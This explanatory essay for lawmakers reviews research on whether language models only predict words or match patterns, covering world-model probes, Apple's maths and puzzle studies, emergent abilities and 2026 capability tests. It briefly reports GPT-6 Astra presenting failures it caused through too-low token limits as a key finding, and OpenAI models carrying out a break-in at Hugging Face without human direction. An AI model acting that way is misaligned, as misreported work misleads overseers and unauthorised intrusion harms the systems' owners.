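To find out what next-token prediction can produce without post-training, researchers have trained small networks on sequences from simple worlds whose rules they know completely. The best-known experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of their opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

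After training, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then tested whether the network's internal numbers encoded the board, using a probe, a small separate program that predicts what is on each square from those numbers alone. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

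A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed. If the network relied on this internal board, its predictions should have changed to fit the new position, and they did. Across 1,000 cases, the predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for positions that can't occur in a legal game, which the network could not have seen in training.

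Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the investigation with seven language models and recovered the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy. Next-token prediction can therefore lead a network to track a situation nobody described to it. However, Othello has simple, fixed rules, and the network had millions of games to learn from.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why good predictions alone don't prove that a network has done this. They proved that, in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model whose next-token predictions are exactly right has recovered all the rules. But a model that is almost always right may have recovered none of them. For example, in one version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until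 every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained three networks to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, destination and turns so far. The first learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, the second from shortest routes calculated with randomly varied street lengths, and the third from random wandering. All three predicted a legal turn almost every time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

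Vafa and colleagues then forced the taxi to take random detours. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid rides from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance, to 8%. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-wandering network's directions, which contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

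This became a well-known argument that good prediction can conceal poor understanding. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later changed part of that argument by finding an accurate map inside the network trained on random wandering. When the researchers edited the network's internal record of the taxi's position to place it at another intersection, the network chose the turn that led from there to the destination in 93% of 200 cases. Its errors came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position, especially on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were rare in training. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

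The networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps, as the table shows. The first column of figures comes from Vafa and colleagues. The other columns come from Beckmann and colleagues, whose detour test forced an unlikely turn three times out of four.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections that a probe identified reliably | Moves for which a probe found the next intersection | Rides completed with detours |
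|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | almost 100% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | almost 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

All three networks were trained on the same task and scored nearly the same on it, yet only one learned the map. The difference came mainly from the training data, so the task can't have been what stopped the other two from learning it. The random routes were more numerous and more varied, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these mattered. Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with Othello, where the network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on far fewer championship games failed at once.

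They also tested commercial chatbots of the time on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. A model can therefore answer standard questions correctly without applying the rules behind them consistently.

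### Orbits without gravity

A model may predict events accurately without having found the scientific law behind them. Vafa et al. (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets, and it predicted orbits accurately. But when they repeatedly retrained it on small sets of new examples, it did not generalize from them in line with Newton's laws. It behaved as though it had learned a separate rule of thumb for each task.

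The method worked as expected in simpler worlds. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes one in which a frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. Models could largely work out the arrangement of the pads from the calls alone, but they did worse as the researchers added dimensions.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge ran a headline about a Harvard and MIT study that said AI models "are not ready to make scientific discoveries". The study's abstract limits its finding about gravity to models trained on orbital paths, a condition the headline left out.

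*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The network started training with no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it never fully learned this. The force of gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, so a network that represents their positions imprecisely can't calculate the force properly.

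Liu and colleagues gave coordinates to their network as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and extended the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force, as in Newton's account. In both cases, they trained it to predict the next position.

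Predicting what comes next therefore doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning the underlying law. But Liu and colleagues used idealised orbits around a single sun, and they already knew that Newton's law needs only the latest positions. A scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. Their network also predicted numbers rather than tokens, so the result applies more to learning by prediction in general than to chatbots.

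### What lawmakers can infer

The slogan does justify some caution. Fluent text may be false, because the first stage of training rewards predicting what people tend to write. A system that does well in ordinary conditions may also fail in unusual ones, as the taxi networks did when given detours. An agency that wants to use a chatbot to assess benefit claims should therefore test it on unusual claims as well as typical ones.

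Researchers have found planning, calculation and the ability to keep track of a situation, each in at least one network that produces its output one token at a time, so the slogan doesn't justify concluding that a model can't do these things. It also doesn't establish who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible.

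Lawmakers should be equally wary of the opposite argument, that a model must understand chemistry because it predicts text about chemistry so well. The multiplication example shows only what a model would need in order to predict very well, and the taxi networks show that a model can predict nearly that well without it.

If a company tells a committee that its model only predicts words and so couldn't break into a computer network, members can ask for test results. The tests should cover the product as customers will use it, with its tools connected, and should include cases where the first way in is blocked.

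## Did Apple's studies show that models only match patterns?

The slogan "it only matches patterns" is based on how language models perform in tests, whereas "it only predicts the next word" is based on how engineers train them. It means that a model answers questions by their resemblance to examples in its training data and has no procedure that carries over to new cases. People often base the slogan on two papers by Apple researchers, one on school maths (October 2024) and one on puzzles (June 2025).

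### School maths with new numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is based on GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school maths questions that need only the four basic operations. The best models of 2024 got about 95% of its test questions right. But some of those questions might have been in the training data, and a model that had seen them could score well from memory.

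To check, the researchers chose 100 test questions at random and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They limited what could go in the blanks so that, for example, the answers would still be whole numbers. They then filled each template 50 times to make 50 new tests of 100 questions each. The steps needed to solve each question stayed the same, and the arithmetic was about as hard as before. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples before every question.

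A pupil who knows the method should do about equally well on all 50 tests. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 points higher on its best test than on its worst. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new ones, as one would expect if some of the originals had been in the training data. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names.

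The researchers also made some of the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the bill to $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, leaving $18.

In another set of problems, Apple's researchers added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

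| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant sentence | Fall from original, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% | 67.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% | 31.9 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% | 27.0 |
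| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% | 18.6 |

The abstract mentions drops of "up to 65%", which is roughly the result for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The drop for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, was less than a third of that. Extra conditions barely affected o1-preview, and new names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

The drop caused by new names and numbers is also less certain than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. Critics replied that a score on 100 questions is uncertain too. For a model that gets 87 right, the usual margin of error is nearly seven points either way. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their result would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they don't share. The dispute doesn't affect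 the much larger falls in the column for irrelevant sentences.

Those falls are the paper's best evidence for pattern matching. In most school questions every number matters, so a model that has learned from such questions will tend to use every number it finds. The remark about small kiwis could make a reader wonder whether they count, and the researchers didn't give the questions to schoolchildren for comparison. Another question is less ambiguous. It lists the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The right answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

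Solved examples and extra training didn't reliably fix the problem. Several models showed no clear improvement after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting sentence, although some weaker models improved a great deal. The researchers also trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 questions with one added condition. It got slightly better at such questions but worse at questions with two added conditions. They took this as a sign that more training data wouldn't improve reasoning, yet in the same appendix they suggested that better training data and post-training might explain why the o1 models did so much better than the rest.

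The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logical reasoning. They offered this as a hypothesis about current models, and wrote that the matching went beyond memorised words to more abstract steps of reasoning. The claim that AI "only matches patterns" omits the uncertainty, the restriction to current models and the strong results for o1-preview. However, the researchers came close to the slogan themselves when they wrote in a caption that the results suggest "the fragility or lack of reasoning".

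### Four puzzles

By 2025 the leading companies were selling reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on puzzles. Researchers can make these puzzles harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and a simulator can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
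|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
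| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The main comparison was between models that reason at length and closely related models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on or off, and DeepSeek-R1 beside DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. One wrong move made the whole attempt a failure.

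On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On hard ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

The researchers were most surprised by how the length of the models' written reasoning changed. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, up to about the point where their accuracy collapsed. After that they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude.

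The working also contained complete attempts at a solution, which the researchers ran through the simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then went on to try wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it tried wrong ones first and reached the right one late. Past the point of collapse, it never found a correct solution and often stuck with an early mistake.

Finally, the researchers put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt. They expected this to help, but it didn't in either the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping. The Hanoi result is striking because the method they supplied determines every move. For checker jumping, they supplied only a search procedure, which tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it faithfully would still have had to search a lot, so its failure doesn't show that it couldn't follow a list of instructions.

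### How long is an answer?

The fiercest dispute about the paper was over the length of the answers. To move n discs in the Tower of Hanoi, one first moves the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then puts the n − 1 discs back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^n − 1 for n discs. Each new disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and 10 discs need 1,023.

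Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that such lists were too long to be a fair test. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a list of up to about 6,400 moves would fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. The last column below separately shows the chance of a perfect list if a model gets each move right 99% of the time (an invented figure).

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect list at 99% per move |
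|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

No model could have written out a solution for 13 discs within the limit, however well it reasoned. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern about large puzzles, and their revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs.

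But the models had started failing at seven or eight discs, where the list takes up only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen noticed this too, and suggested that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. A Twitter user who repeated the test had found a model writing that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". To show that the models could produce the method, Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

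Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment. An earlier version wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, and it gave the wrong number of tokens per move. Lawsen publicly corrected both mistakes, but the correction weakened the case, because the original figures put the limit at six or seven discs, close to where the models failed.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made mistakes long before they ran short of space. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255. Keeping the answer short doesn't explain an illegal move. They also said that asking for a program misses the point, since programs for this puzzle are well known and probably in the training data. Similarly, a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already has the answer and wants to see whether the student can do the working.

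A later paper, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), supports Apple's researchers on output length. It gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. No answer was cut off, and the paper concluded that token limits weren't the main constraint.

The limit on output explains the failures at 13 discs and above but not those at eight, so it remains unclear what the failures at eight show about reasoning. As the last column of the table illustrates, a steady error rate of 1% per move would turn a good score at five discs into a terrible one at eight. Scores could therefore collapse without any sudden change in what the model was doing. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the errors came from randomness in choosing tokens by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to 0, so that it always picked the likeliest token. It still failed at eight discs, scoring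 slightly below the 18.2% it got with the usual randomness. This rules out unlucky token choices as the explanation, but not a steady error rate, because the likeliest token can also be wrong.

A model that makes a mistake once in a hundred moves isn't reliable, which matters to anyone who wants to use it for a long procedure. But it may still be following the right method, whereas the slogan that models only match patterns implies that it has no method.

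### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's other objection was to the river crossings. Those with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the original paper included them, and the models got zero for failing to solve them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines the Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing, also describes some of the original crossings as mathematically unsolvable.

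Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs in the revised version of their paper. They said their finding still held because most of the models already failed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually got no further than the fourth crossing, although it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves.

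This contrast is better evidence for pattern matching than the collapse at eight discs, because an 11-step answer is too short for its length to explain the failure. The researchers suggested that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, so these rarely appeared in the models' training data. Lawsen argued instead that uneven results like these arise because the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas some shorter puzzles offer many possible moves at every step. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with only three pairs there is little to search through. Both explanations could be partly right. Telling them apart would require knowing how often each puzzle appears in the training data, which the companies that build the leading models don't publish.

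The text of *The Illusion of Thinking* is more careful than its unqualified title. The introduction raises the question of whether the models can reason in general or use "different forms of pattern matching", and the paper never claims to settle it. It concludes that reasoning fails to generalise "beyond certain complexity thresholds", and it calls its puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". It also reports that reasoning models had an advantage at medium difficulty, which someone who hears only the title would not expect. Neither Apple paper draws any conclusion about regulation, so any lawmaker who took the slogan as a reason to worry less about AI did not get that idea from the papers.

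### Proofs that nobody had written before

Both papers tested models that developers have since replaced, and studies of AI's limits usually lag behind the technology. But the slogan is about language models in general, so later models are a fair test of it. Mirzadeh and colleagues provided a standard for that test when they defined logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The proof of an open mathematical problem is a very clear example, because the model has no finished solution to remember.

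On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. They look almost the same, and for a 20-by-20 grid each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant can be calculated with a shortcut whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs establish that no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent.

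On 8 September, OpenAI had published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that, according to the equations, the speed of a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can become infinite. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. How much the agents relied on human work is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

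Computer programs have checked these proofs. Both companies used one such program, Lean, for VP ≠ VNP. Proof checkers like Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so they would reject text that merely resembles a proof. This answers the main worry behind *GSM-Symbolic*, that a model might copy the look of reasoning without the logic.

The models probably combined techniques from their training, as human mathematicians combine techniques they have learned. But if "pattern matching" includes finding a correct proof that experts had failed to find for more than 40 years, the term gives no reason to expect models to fail at new problems. In the narrower sense that people who use the slogan usually intend, the models that wrote these proofs did more than match patterns.

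The proofs are weaker evidence about reliability, because they show that AI can do something at least once but not how often it fails. If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they worked on the problem for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. Failed attempts hardly matter in mathematics, where a checker can reject any number of them and keep the one correct proof, but most work has no such checker.

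### Ordinary work at Epoch

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on that kind of work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and staff judged the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

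The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do. Lawsen accused Apple's researchers of the same mistake, but it is much clearer in this case.

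Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would have.

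The finding of "none on any task" needs caveats as much as Apple's results do, because it covers only the tasks of one research organisation with demanding standards, not AI in general. In October, Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes failure on the rest less informative, as with the tests built around a model's mistakes that Bowman criticised. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to replacing the staff.

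The failures don't support the slogan either. A new employee can reason well and still design a cluttered chart or miss the main finding in a dataset. Epoch's results are evidence against a different claim, that a system able to solve famous maths problems must also be able to do an analyst's job. Ability in one field is a poor guide to ability in another, even when both are technical. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra has a record score of 170 for maths but only 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

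Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls this unevenness "jagged" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies as artificial general intelligence, which he defines narrowly as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors, and a question like Apple's about kiwis would probably not reveal them.

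The Remote Labor Index samples a broader range of work than one office. Human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video animation, with what a paid professional delivered. When the index began, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a figure of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That is more than six times as high, but clients would still have done better to give about five projects in six to the professional.

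## Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow?

Tests like Apple's and Epoch's measure existing models. Lawmakers who write safety rules also need to know what the next model will be able to do, and whether its developers will find out before or after they build it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers in a dispute over how to read test scores gave three answers, which other people shortened to the slogans "AI develops abilities nobody expected", "emergent abilities are a mirage" and "AI poses no existential threat".

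### A flat line and then a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They added that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. Their evidence was a set of graphs of published results, plotting each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. The score stays near the level of guessing across models of very different sizes, then rises steeply.

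The best-known graph shows scores on arithmetic, mostly with three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA at every size below 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the network's design or its training to predict the next token. Google's PaLM had neither of the changes they proposed, but it beat guessing at 540 billion parameters.

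Wei and colleagues warned that risks, such as deception and the production of harmful content, could emerge in the same way. They also cautioned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, which matters for regulation. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, perhaps because Google had used better training data.

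### Ten digits at once

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a sudden jump can come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and that the digits are independent of one another. The chance of getting all L digits right is then p^L. For a ten-digit answer:

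| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 | almost 0 |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. A researcher who counts wrong digits sees steady progress, while one who counts only perfect answers sees almost none and then a steep climb to about 0.35. Short tests make this worse, as the last column shows. A model that gets half its digits right will usually score zero on 100 questions, so it looks unable to add.

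Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged that the digits of a real sum aren't independent, but they found that GPT-3 behaved roughly as the formula predicts. They tested four sizes of the model on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the digits that needed correcting, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Wei and colleagues' earlier figures also fit this explanation. GPT-3 managed three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits, and a longer answer has more digits to get wrong.

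The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. Most of the claims of emergence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model's first choice among several options is correct. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced jumps deliberately by changing the scoring. Networks that recognised handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row.

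Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote in 2022 that exact-match scoring might "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer.

### When only the whole answer counts

An all-or-nothing score may still be the right one. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer for policymakers from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei similarly defended the original graphs, arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

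The same is often true of harm. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. If a model's chance of success at each step improves from 50% to 90%, it goes from completing one attack in a thousand to about one in three. Its developers would see steady progress, but a hospital with a vulnerable network would go from relatively safe to in danger within a year. Danger could also come earlier than the table suggests. If the attacker can retry each step once, the weaker model completes about one attack in 18.

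Gradual improvement with size can also look sudden to the public. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Anyone who tried only those two would have seen a leap in any skill that improved steadily across the sizes in between. Gradual improvement can also be fast. AISI reports that leading models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by the time of its trends report.

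Some researchers think certain jumps in ability are real however they are measured. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even with scores that give partial credit. The paper also objected to one of the smooth measures in the "mirage" paper, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives each option. One model might always give four options 25% each, while another always puts 100% on the first. Neither has learned anything about the questions, and both are right a quarter of the time, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.75 and the second 1.5. An improving Brier score may therefore mean only that a model has become less confident.

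*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during a single training run. "Mirage" is therefore a good description of the arithmetic results but too strong for emergence in general.

### From in-context learning to "no existential threat"

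Lu and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (ACL 2024). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model can usually supply the fourth translation. Lu and colleagues concluded that supposedly emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). On this view, a chatbot that answers questions about social situations has become better at following instructions without acquiring a separate understanding of people.

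This conflicts with Wei's findings less than it seems to. The models in Wei's main graphs also saw examples in their prompts, so those graphs already measured in-context learning. Wei and colleagues asked whether a large model can do things with examples that a small one can't, while Lu and colleagues asked whether the large model would have the ability without examples. The answer could be yes to the first question and no to the second if large models are simply better at learning from a prompt. The first question matters more to someone worried about misuse, because a criminal can include examples in the prompt.

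The press release, University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), went much further. Its first sentence reports the finding that language models can't learn independently or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". That last clause turns a finding about how particular models do their tasks into a conclusion about the safety of language models in general. The release also called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and said that companies could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", though people could still misuse them.

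The word "meaning" implies two further claims. One is that a language model could threaten humanity only by picking up skills that nobody had asked it to use. The other is that later models would have the same limits as those tested. The UK government cited an early version of the paper in 2023, so at least the first experiments used models from that year or earlier. The release supported the second claim with a forecast that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". The AI-written proofs of 2026 show that the forecast was wrong, although developers used new training methods as well as larger models to produce them.

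In the release's last paragraph, Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt, who led the research, cautioned that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". News coverage still widened the claim, as it usually does when a press release has already exaggerated. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* opened by reporting a finding that "artificial intelligence doesn't actually pose an existential risk to humans", although the research was only about language models.

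The co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, defended the conclusion six months later in a post for policymakers, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (Tayyar Madabushi, 2025), so the exaggeration can't be blamed on a press officer. He argued that a model needs explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, and therefore follows directions and doesn't reason or plan on its own. In his view, the fear of catastrophe depends on models developing such abilities unpredictably, and nobody has evidence that they do, so governments should concentrate on existing harms such as fake news. He accepted that a completely different technology might be dangerous but saw no sign of one.

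This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a chatbot will spontaneously start making plans. But it doesn't address the risk that a person or another program will give a capable model harmful instructions. In 2023, programmers were already building software that prompts a model to write a plan and then prompts it again to carry out each step. OpenAI's models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face without human direction, which is hard to reconcile with "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", though the break-in was nowhere near an existential threat.

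### The three versions in policy papers

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, kept most of the researchers' caveats. It reprinted Wei's graphs as evidence that abilities may appear suddenly, but it also cited the "mirage" paper and noted that other researchers contested this interpretation. It used the early version of Lu's paper for the modest point that models often solve complex problems with rules of thumb that would fail on similar problems. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a model would gain from more computation and data, which didn't depend on who was right about the graphs.

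Other accounts of emergence were simpler. The television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", a phrase close to the one in Chris Murphy's post about chemistry. CSET notes that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included models teaching themselves. Policy groups were more careful but still treated it as settled that new abilities appear unexpectedly. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* lists "the sudden emergence of unexpected capabilities" among the problems regulators face. Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* advised policymakers to assume that more advanced systems will have new and dangerous abilities. That advice is a defensible precaution even if every ability grows smoothly.

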